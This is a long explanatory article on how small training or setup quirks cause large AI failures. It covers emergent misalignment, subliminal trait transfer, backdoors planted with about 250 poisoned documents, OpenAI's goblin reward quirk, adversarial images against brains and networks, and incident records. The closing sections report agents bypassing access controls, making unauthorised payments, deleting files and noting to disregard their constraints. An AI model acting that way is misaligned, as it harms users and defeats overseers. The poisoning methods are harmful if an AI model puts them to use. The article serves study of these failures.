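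If the shared part, a, is 2 and the topic-specific part, b, is 1, other topics get 80% as much push as coding does. An adjustment confined to coding can use only the topic-specific part, so it has to be about 2.2 times as large as one that spreads to other topics. One way to force the confined adjustment is to include ordinary replies on other topics in the training data, because the smaller adjustment would make those replies worse.

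Real models are not linear, but research on them supports the same conclusion. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment is much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, by measures of efficiency and stability (summarized in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). An efficient solution fits the training examples with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits them when the weights change slightly. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes a similar argument, in which the broad solution also has a lower training loss and more influence on how the model predicts its original training text.

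Zhang and colleagues then looked for a way to avoid the broad solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice using different schedules for the size of the training steps, hoping that one would produce a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference. The search was modest, since it varied only the schedule, not the data.

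Harmful behavior learned in fine-tuning can spread broadly but unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give less harmful answers to the more distant prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 would mean that harm always falls as distance grows.

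The format of the training examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect in testing, where questions phrased like the training examples drew more harmful answers. Whether a quirk spreads to a new prompt therefore depends on how close that prompt is to the training examples inside the model, where prompts that seem unrelated to a person may be close together.

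Researchers disagree about what the fine-tuning changes. One explanation is that the original model already contains something like a malicious character, learned from human writing, and fine-tuning strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated training subjects shared a small group of directions in the model's internal numbers before fine-tuning. Removing the activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

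Li and colleagues reject this explanation. In an Olmo model, the direction associated with misalignment was nearly the same after training on medical and on financial advice, with an average similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, or effectively none. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made it more misaligned.

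The results are compatible in principle, since the models may share several directions even if the strongest one differs between them. The experiments that removed and added activity are better evidence about causes than a comparison of directions, but they don't explain why the layout of the data matters so much. Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing accounts are based on different models, datasets and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

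It is unclear whether ordinary training can undo the damage. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmless examples, even from another subject, notably reduced misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment, and the model remained aligned through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the recovered model again. They tested only one model, but researchers who report a rapid recovery now have to rule out such a side effect.

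### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

The insecure code was visibly bad, but in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) passed a trait from one model to another through data in which neither people nor software could find any sign of the trait.

1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. A filter removed every reply that was not a plain list in a fixed format.
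4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal.

In the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, student models named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite (Nature Asia, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026). Traits also passed to students through code and step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems.

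Misalignment also passed from teacher to student this way. Cloud and colleagues had a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code generate lists of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. In another experiment, they kept only correct and harmless reasoning from a misaligned teacher, and students trained on it also became misaligned. Neither language models nor the researchers, who read many examples themselves, could reliably detect the traits in the data.

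The effect usually occurred only when the teacher and student were built on the same model. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a common starting point in training.

A theorem in their paper explains why the starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For some input, let J be the table that lists how much each output changes per unit of change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the original model by about JΔ. A student that starts with the original weights and takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs changes its weights by

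step = η · Jᵀ J Δ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved toward the teacher, multiply this step by the teacher's own change:

Δ · step = η · ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. It moves closer unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for that input. The input can be anything, including a list of numbers.

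Suppose a model has two weights, u and v. Its tendency to produce a certain number is u + 3v, and its tendency to say "owl" is 2u + v. A developer creates a teacher model by adding 0.2 to u and 0.1 to v, which happens to raise both tendencies by 0.5. A student that learns only to match the teacher's number tendency adds 0.05 to u and 0.15 to v, the smallest change that works. Its owl tendency rises by 0.25, half as much as the teacher's. In another model, where the owl tendency is 2u − v, training a student the same way would lower its owl tendency by 0.05.

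The theorem covers one small step, but fine-tuning takes many, and moving closer to the teacher's weights does not guarantee that the student picks up a particular trait. Still, a simpler experiment shows that the effect can be large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small network with one set of outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and another, the "ghost" outputs, with no task. Both sets depend on the same earlier layers. A teacher learns to recognize digits, and a student that started with the same weights learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs for images of random noise. Cloud and colleagues found that such a student could then classify digits, although it had never trained on one. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* attributes this to the shared layers, which the student adjusts to copy the ghost outputs.

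### What carries the trait

More explanations for language models appeared in 2026. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) summarizes one in which the teacher's instruction has about the same effect as adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, and fine-tuning builds that direction into the student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher almost as a random network, whose lists of numbers carry meaningless traces that only a near-identical student can pick up. This second explanation would account for why shuffling the numbers, or paraphrasing text, destroyed the effect in earlier experiments.

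In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. They used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training text. For each kind of pair, they trained many students on numbers generated by a teacher and counted the students that favored the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

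| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the animal, compared with a matched control. A common starting point is not necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes that a common starting point is enough to pull the student toward the teacher but does not rule out other causes.

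Tang and colleagues also built artificial lists by drawing each number independently, matching only how often the teacher used it. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. So the trait can be carried partly by simple frequencies, which a statistician could check, and partly by something subtler, in a mix that depends on the model. The signal survived both scrambling and a change of model, which weakens the account in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, at least for small models.

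Companies often train a student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than finished text. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this transfer came through the probabilities for animal names. The teacher gave the word "bear" a higher probability even when the text never mentioned one, and leaving animal names out of the comparison sharply reduced the effect. A developer who filters only the text would miss this signal.

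These experiments extend the view that models respond to real patterns people cannot see. Unlike the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, most of the signal in the number lists seems to reflect the model that wrote them and nothing in the outside world. Buckner would call such a pattern an artifact. The traits studied so far have been simple, mainly favorite animals and trees, and the *Nature* paper leaves open how more complex traits would transfer.

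### Two hundred and fifty documents

In both of these experiments, the quirk appeared throughout the fine-tuning set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked how few tampered documents can affect a model when the rest of its training data is ordinary text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

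Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Here the trigger was a certain phrase, and the behavior was writing gibberish after it. The backdoor did not form reliably in any model with 100 documents, but it formed at every model size with 250. Perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text.

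The tampered documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 420,000. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

600 million parameters: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

13 billion parameters: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

For the largest model, about one training token in 620,000 came from a tampered document. That was less than a twentieth of the share for the smallest model, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

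A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so even twenty times as much of it doesn't teach the model a different response to that phrase. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. In emergent misalignment, however, the share of bad examples matters. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the fine-tuning examples contained insecure code. The good examples in that case cover the same kind of request as the bad ones, so they teach the model to respond differently.

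The stakes in the main experiment were low because a model that writes gibberish is obviously broken and not dangerous, only useless. Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful behavior by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of tampered examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that nobody knows how far the pattern holds for larger models or for harder goals, such as planting flaws in code. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the same number of documents may not work for training sets of many trillions of tokens. An attacker must also get the documents into the data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle, and the effect must survive the later stages of training. In another test, a trigger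 made a Pythia model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

This backdoor stays contained in the sense that the models behaved normally without the trigger, and in the German test even similar-looking phrases rarely set it off. But ordinary tests will not find a quirk that appears only after one phrase.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

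The fourth case was unplanned. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT's tone had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in its metaphors asked colleagues to include them in the investigation of these complaints. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue them at the time.

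With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common and were concentrated in Nerdy, a playful personality that was one of several ChatGPT offered at the time. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of all other ChatGPT responses.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language but did not mention goblins. The model learned to mention them through reinforcement learning, in which it writes several answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that contained either word, which no one had intended.

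That explains goblins in the Nerdy personality, but a third of the mentions came from elsewhere, even though the company applied the score only when the Nerdy instructions were present. During training, the habit spread to other answers along with the style, and creatures became more common there by nearly the same proportion as in Nerdy answers.

The quirk then also spread through reused outputs. Developers often fine-tune models on answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. If those answers mention goblins slightly too often, the next model mentions them even more often and passes the habit on through its own answers. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

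OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty score and filtered creature words out of training data. Withdrawing the personality reduced GPT-5.4's use of these words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to avoid mentioning goblins, which suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's weights.

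OpenAI has strong evidence of where the habit began, because the scores can be counted, but weaker evidence of how much each route contributed. The parallel rise shows that the habit could spread without reused outputs, and the goblins in the fine-tuning data show that a loop was possible, but the company does not report comparing models trained with and without those examples. The case still fits the engineering view fairly well, because OpenAI traced the fault to one reward and removed it, although the habit had already reached another generation of models.

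### When a quirk stays where it is

These cases differ in how much of the harm was intended. Souly and colleagues deliberately created a backdoor, so their result is a security finding. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher its trait on purpose, but the same transfer could happen to a company that trains one model on another's filtered output without knowing about the trait. Betley and colleagues chose to train on insecure code but did not intend the broader misbehavior that followed. Only the goblins arose entirely in normal product development.

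Emergent misalignment could probably also arise by accident, without a developer writing bad examples. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning, including the kind that companies use for their products. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The worst-rated answers caused broad misalignment. The best-rated answers also caused some, though less, whereas harmless replies had almost no effect in the tests by Domingues and colleagues. The misalignment from the best-rated answers may have come more from fine-tuning partly overwriting earlier safety training than from anything harmful in the chemistry.

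Quirks often stay contained, and the experiments suggest when. The surest protection is training data that contradict the quirk outside the context where it belongs. Mixing in enough secure code prevents emergent misalignment, whereas a few thousand bad examples alone have nothing to counteract them. A clear reason in the prompt also helps, as the requests for flawed teaching material showed, because the model can then tie the behavior to the request. Finally, the harm fades on prompts that the model represents very differently from the training examples.

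A quirk can be confined to inputs that contain a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger was present, and the broad misalignment then appeared only with the trigger. A developer can easily miss this kind of misalignment, because the model passes every test that leaves the trigger out. Subliminal learning usually disappears or shrinks to a point or two when the model being trained has a different base model from the one that generated the data. Switching base models is therefore a practical but incomplete precaution for a company that trains on generated data.

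Reading the data is the weakest protection. It would have caught the insecure code but not the misalignment that followed, and it failed on the number lists. It could have caught the goblins if anyone had thought to look for them. People noticed the goblins because the word is rare and funny, and a program could count how often it appeared. If a reward had instead nudged a model toward slightly more confident medical advice, there would have been no obvious word to search for, and the same loop could have run for several generations before anyone noticed.

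## Whether brains are less fragile than neural networks

A photograph altered to fool a network usually looks unchanged to a person, so many researchers treat animal vision as a standard of stability that networks fail to meet. If animal vision has no weak points, that counts against Carlson and Doyle. But most of these photographs came from searches for changes that fool networks, so they don't test how well people would withstand changes designed to fool people.

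The experiments that address this measure image changes in two ways. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and some researchers cap the change to any one value. An ordinary network's accuracy can fall to zero with a cap of 8 levels. Others cap the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each value rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 30 means a typical change of about 20 levels per value:

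30 ÷ √150,528 × 255 ≈ 20

### People shown altered photographs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on photographs altered to fool neural networks. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to limit further processing. The researchers designed the changes, of up to 32 levels per pixel, to fool ten networks at once, and built the blurring of the human eye into those networks. Participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes than when the researchers added the same changes upside down, so a general loss of image quality can't explain the whole effect.

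The effect on people was small. In an experiment of the same design and size, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*). By contrast, the images of Elsayed and colleagues had a success rate of 57% to 89% against two networks that were not used to design them.

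With unlimited time, people generally label such images correctly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may use its many feedback connections to correct a first impression. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to changes that nobody can find by searching networks that lack feedback connections. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

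Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit, in experiments that Google DeepMind publicized in January 2024. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, in which they compared two altered copies of the same photograph. For example, they saw two copies of a photograph of a vase, one changed so that networks would label it a cat and the other a truck, and chose the more cat-like copy. The cap on the changes ranged from 2 to 16 levels. People agreed with the networks 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias was reliable even at 2 levels. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly.

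A bias of a few points is much less serious than a failure of vision, but it is relevant to the view that models respond to real patterns people cannot see. Buckner proposed distinguishing real patterns from artifacts by checking whether very different learning methods detect the same ones. A human brain differs from an image classifier in many ways, so if people respond even faintly to the same changes, at least some of the patterns are probably in the photographs themselves.

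However, forced choices can exaggerate such agreement. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how networks had labeled images that often looked meaningless, and around 90% of participants did better than chance in some experiments. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and found that, with 48 labels to choose from, the average participant had agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. In a new experiment with four labels, agreement fell from 50% to 28.5%, close to chance, when the wrong labels also fitted some obvious feature of the image, such as an orange curve. This objection applies less to the DeepMind comparison, because both pictures are copies of one photograph.

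In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) measured how much a picture of a human face has to change before people label it as a monkey's, and the reverse. They recorded face-selective neurons in two monkeys and fitted a network to 22 neurons from one of them. This network was one of several guides they used to design the changes. People online then had at least a second to look at each picture. With the best method, getting people to label half of the human faces as monkeys took a mean squared change of 750, compared with 2.1 for a group of 14 networks. For getting monkey faces labeled as human, the figures were 550 and 4.3.

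Yuan and colleagues conclude that people's thresholds were over 100 times as high as the networks', but that ratio compares squared changes. In one direction, the typical change per value was about 27 levels for people and 1.4 for networks. In the other, it was about 23 for people and 2.1 for networks. People therefore withstood changes 11 to 19 times as large. Yuan and colleagues add that their ratio is probably too high, because they could search the networks much more thoroughly than they could search people.

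The ranking even reversed when random noise was turned into a face. People needed a mean squared change of about 70, by extrapolation, while the networks needed 5,310. People readily see faces in noise, and the networks also had a stricter test, because "human face" had to beat about 1,000 other labels.

### Searching with a better guide

To search a brain directly, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognizes objects. They defined each site's sensitivity as

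largest change in response found ÷ normal variation in response between photographs

The monkey saw each image for 100 milliseconds. The researchers began with a robust network. After each day's session, they fitted a network to the recorded responses and used it to design stronger image changes for the next day. For changes of length 1, which is smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white, the effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days and was much larger than the effect of random noise.

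The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. The monkey's measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because a better search for damaging changes could only raise it, whereas Guo and colleagues could calculate the most damaging changes for the networks from their exact weights. Photographs from a site's least preferred category, altered by changes of length 10, drove it to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for its most preferred category.

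*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether robust networks could also be used to find image changes that alter what people report seeing. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine groups of animals. Changes designed with a standard network hardly affected their answers. With changes of length 30 designed using a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers designed changes to make people see a particular group, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time was not the main cause.

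People still needed a change about twice as large as robust networks of the same kind did. This gap is far smaller than the one Yuan and colleagues found, but they compared people with ordinary networks.

| Task | Viewing time | Change per color value | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two labels | 63–71 ms | Up to 32 levels | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| Pick the more cat-like copy | Unlimited | Up to 2–16 levels | 3 to 7 points above chance |
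| Human or monkey face | At least 1 s | Typically 23–27 levels | Half of the faces relabeled |
| Choose among nine animal groups | 200 ms | Typically 20 levels | About 90% of answers changed |

The people in the nine-group experiment may not have made mistakes. A change of 20 levels is visible, and a dog picture altered that much may really look like a bird. Elsayed and colleagues could treat an unhurried person's judgment as the correct answer, but that standard doesn't work when unhurried people change their answers too. The same doubt applies to tests of networks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes of at most 8 levels, found by attacking one classifier, "not infrequently" altered what people saw as well, yet standard benchmarks count every such case as an error by the network.

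### Why a weak search makes any system look robust

A system's response to small changes is often close to linear. When it is, a change at an angle φ from the most damaging direction has roughly cos φ times the effect of the worst change of the same length. For a random direction in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the cosine is typically about 1/388, as it is for a linear classifier. If a guide picks a direction with a cosine of 0.14, the change has a much larger effect than a random one, but the system still looks about seven times as robust as it is.

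*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared models of motion vision in the fruit fly. The models share one wiring diagram, taken from maps of real fly brains, and learned the same task, but their learned values differ. The directions in which two of them were most sensitive had an average cosine of only 0.14. The smallest change that reversed the direction of motion in one model's output also reversed it in another's only 15% of the time. Nobody has a model of a human brain that matches it nearly as closely as these models match each other.

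Standard networks are especially poor guides for finding small image changes that affect people. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, built models that predict activity in the human visual cortex from a network's internal numbers. Models based on different networks predicted brain scans about equally well. But changes too small for people to notice caused large errors in the predictions of models based on standard networks, and a change that worked on one of these models often failed on another. A search guided by a standard network mostly finds quirks of that network. This probably explains why people ignored the changes that Gaziv and colleagues found using standard networks.

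Robust networks are better guides to human perception, but they still differ a lot from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 1,008 pictures generated so that two robust networks gave different labels with high confidence. For example, one network labeled a picture a lion and the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On pictures aimed at a given network, that network's label matched a person's choice 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other viewers matched the person's choice at least 85% of the time.

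The same networks matched people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures aimed at other networks. A network therefore agrees with people much more often when it isn't the target, and the people in these experiments are never the target. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each brain may have its own weak points, which stay hidden because nobody can target one person's visual system directly. Reznik and colleagues used new images, so their experiment tests the quality of the guides more than sensitivity to small changes.

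### Gradients, neurons and moving eyes

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate its gradient, meaning how much each pixel value affects the output. Nobody can do this for a living brain, so the closest available test uses the fly models. Dhawan used their gradients to search for the smallest change that would make them report the opposite direction for a moving pattern. The fly models withstood changes about twice as large as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters did, but larger ordinary networks did nearly as well. Biological wiring may therefore give little protection by itself. However, the models are a doubtful substitute for flies, because they don't reproduce an illusion of motion that flies experience.

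Recordings from neurons measure the brain more directly but don't show what an animal perceives. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) ran six experiments with three monkeys, using changes to pictures that were nearly invisible to the researchers. In one example, a site that normally fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second averaged 514, while neighboring sites hardly changed. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity may correspond to one percept, in which case later stages of the brain could ignore a disturbance that looks large at a single electrode. The experiments did not test what the monkeys perceived.

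Eye movements also complicate the comparison. A classifier receives one fixed grid of pixels, while a person looks at one part of a picture in detail and then at another, so a change has to work for every glance. To imitate these glances, Gaziv and colleagues showed monkeys series of eight crops from one scene, each for about 180 milliseconds. The effect was nearly as strong as in the ordinary experiments (2.9 against 3.2 standard deviations of a site's normal response), but they had computed a separate change for each crop. According to their model, one fixed change added to every image would have no net effect, so an attacker would need to know where the person was about to look.

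These obstacles make brains look more robust than they may be. But the experiments also use brief viewing and forced choices, which make brains look more fragile by exposing hesitations that would not matter in daily life, where a person who is unsure can look again or walk closer.

### Photosensitive seizures

Some people have a seizure when they see a flashing light or a striped pattern, and nobody had to search for this weakness. In *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024) cite an estimate that 1 in 4,000 people are affected. Sensitivity is usually greatest at 10 to 30 flashes per second, according to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials of novel antiseizure medications*. Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri (2026) note in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* that it peaks between the ages of 7 and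 19.

In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent 685 Japanese children to hospital. Jordan and Vanderheiden describe the trigger as large red and blue fields that alternated 12 times per second. The two colors differed in brightness by only 25 candelas per square meter, about an eighth of a typical screen's maximum. Many of those at risk had no warning, because doctors rarely screen for photosensitivity.

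Flashing light triggers a seizure only if it excites a large enough group of neurons in the visual cortex and those neurons fire in rhythm. Regular flashes impose a rhythm, and a larger flashing area excites more of the cortex. Most brains have mechanisms that stop such synchrony from spreading, and in photosensitive people these may be impaired. *An image-computable model for the stimulus selectivity of gamma oscillations* describes one way cortical activity could become unstable. In some circuits, neurons excite each other strongly and inhibition keeps them stable. A strong stimulus can paradoxically reduce that inhibition, after which the activity may die away or grow uncontrollably.

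These seizures resemble the feedback systems that Khammash describes, which amplify disturbances at particular frequencies, more than they resemble a misread photograph. They also fit Carlson and Doyle's prediction about where weak points lie. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* notes that the dangerous kinds of flicker and stripes are rare in nature but common in modern cities. However, nearly everyone sees well without having such seizures, so they can't be an unavoidable consequence of having a visual system.

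Anyone can see a flashing screen, so the stimulus is also not small in the way an adversarial perturbation is. It counts as small only because most people, including the broadcaster in 1997, would expect it to do no harm.

Rules about flashing have worked fairly well. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite a model which estimated that, under British guidelines from 2001, only 0.1% of the people who respond to the strongest flicker would still be at risk. But the rules cover only the products their writers had in mind. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged 9 and 10, who had seizures caused by a popular toy pen.

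### How far the analogy goes

Carefully chosen changes to an image can drive neurons far outside their normal range, and somewhat larger changes can alter what people report seeing. Brains are therefore a less clear counterexample to Carlson and Doyle's argument than they once seemed. The experiments do not show that good vision could not have evolved without these weak points. Showing that would require comparing visual systems that differ in how well they see.

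Ordinary networks are much more fragile than people. Changes of one or two levels make them mislabel a picture with confidence, but no experiment described here has made unhurried people do so with changes that small. A better search would narrow the gap, but closing it would take a large improvement. The units in a standard network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, and several days of refinement had raised the measured sensitivity of the monkey's neurons only 2.7-fold. Robust training removes most of this difference, so much of the fragility of ordinary networks seems to come from their training rather than from the task of recognizing objects.

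The analogy is weaker for other kinds of AI system, because all of these experiments concern vision, mostly of single still images. None tests how a stray character in a prompt affects a reader's understanding compared with a language model's. Even in vision, two systems can be about equally sensitive and fail on different pictures. Reznik and colleagues tested another 17 robust networks and found that they agreed with individual people 67% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people. This mismatch can help someone who uses such a network, because a person who checks its labels will catch many errors that a second person would not have made.

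## How often small causes produce large failures without an attacker

Nobody has counted how often a small accidental change makes an AI system fail badly. In experiments on networks, Go programs and monkeys, researchers chose the changes, so the success rates are a poor guide to normal use. The evidence on normal use comes from companies' repair records, bug reports and logs of interrupted training runs, and each covers only part of the question.

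### Why no count exists

Slightly worse answers usually leave no record. OpenAI looks for them by having models read conversations for signs of trouble. For example, a user who asks for advice may never complain but grow more discouraged as the conversation goes on. That discouragement can reveal that the replies went wrong, but somebody still has to find out why.

When a company notices a failure, it decides whether to publish it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the framework is voluntary and that the industry has no common standard. Earlier that month, researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. According to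 Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had not disclosed this because it was similar to cases it had already shared. Leaving out similar cases may be sensible when choosing examples, but measuring how often failures happen requires counting them too.

Public databases classify incidents mainly by the harm done. For example, the OECD's incident monitor counts *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) as an incident because people actually lost data. The entry's AI-generated explanation attributes the loss to the model malfunctioning and misreading instructions and permissions. It does not identify a faulty setting, prompt or training example, so a reader cannot tell whether the cause was small.

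*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog by the AI evaluation organization METR, scores 44 incidents by how far the agent overstepped its authority and how much it deceived people. Of these, 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. That number reflects how much Anthropic publishes, so it doesn't show whether its models misbehave more often than others.

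Aviation and healthcare have better incident reporting than AI does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that their reporting systems collect detailed data on near misses as well as accidents, which lets investigators find causes and patterns. Near misses are especially important for studying small causes, because a slip that does great harm may have occurred before without doing any.

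### OpenAI's 19 published cases

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini's two articles mostly describe what the agents did and do not sort the cases by cause, so they do not show how many began with a small change or a setup error. One agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

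A small cause is plausible in some of these cases. In the hospital case, the model that graded the agent's work did not consistently mark this behavior as wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writing about a different incident, argues that a scoring program that misses a cheat rewards it and makes it more likely. If that happened here, the misbehavior began with a faulty reward, as OpenAI's goblins did. But a grader that regularly misses rule-breaking is arguably a large flaw, so even a full explanation might not settle whether the cause was small.

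The cases that include a count of failures leave out the total number of episodes. On 27 occasions during training, one model left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. An OpenAI researcher called this relatively infrequent, but 27 times in a thousand training episodes would be far more worrying than 27 in a billion.

### Severe incidents in Microsoft's cloud

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's internal repair records from June 2020 to February 2024. There were about 150 a day or more on average, most of them minor. The researchers selected severe incidents that had a detailed explanation of the cause and sorted them by hand. Company policy kept them from publishing the number of incidents, so the paper gives only the share in each category.

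| Root cause | Share of severe incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty GPUs produced gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance |
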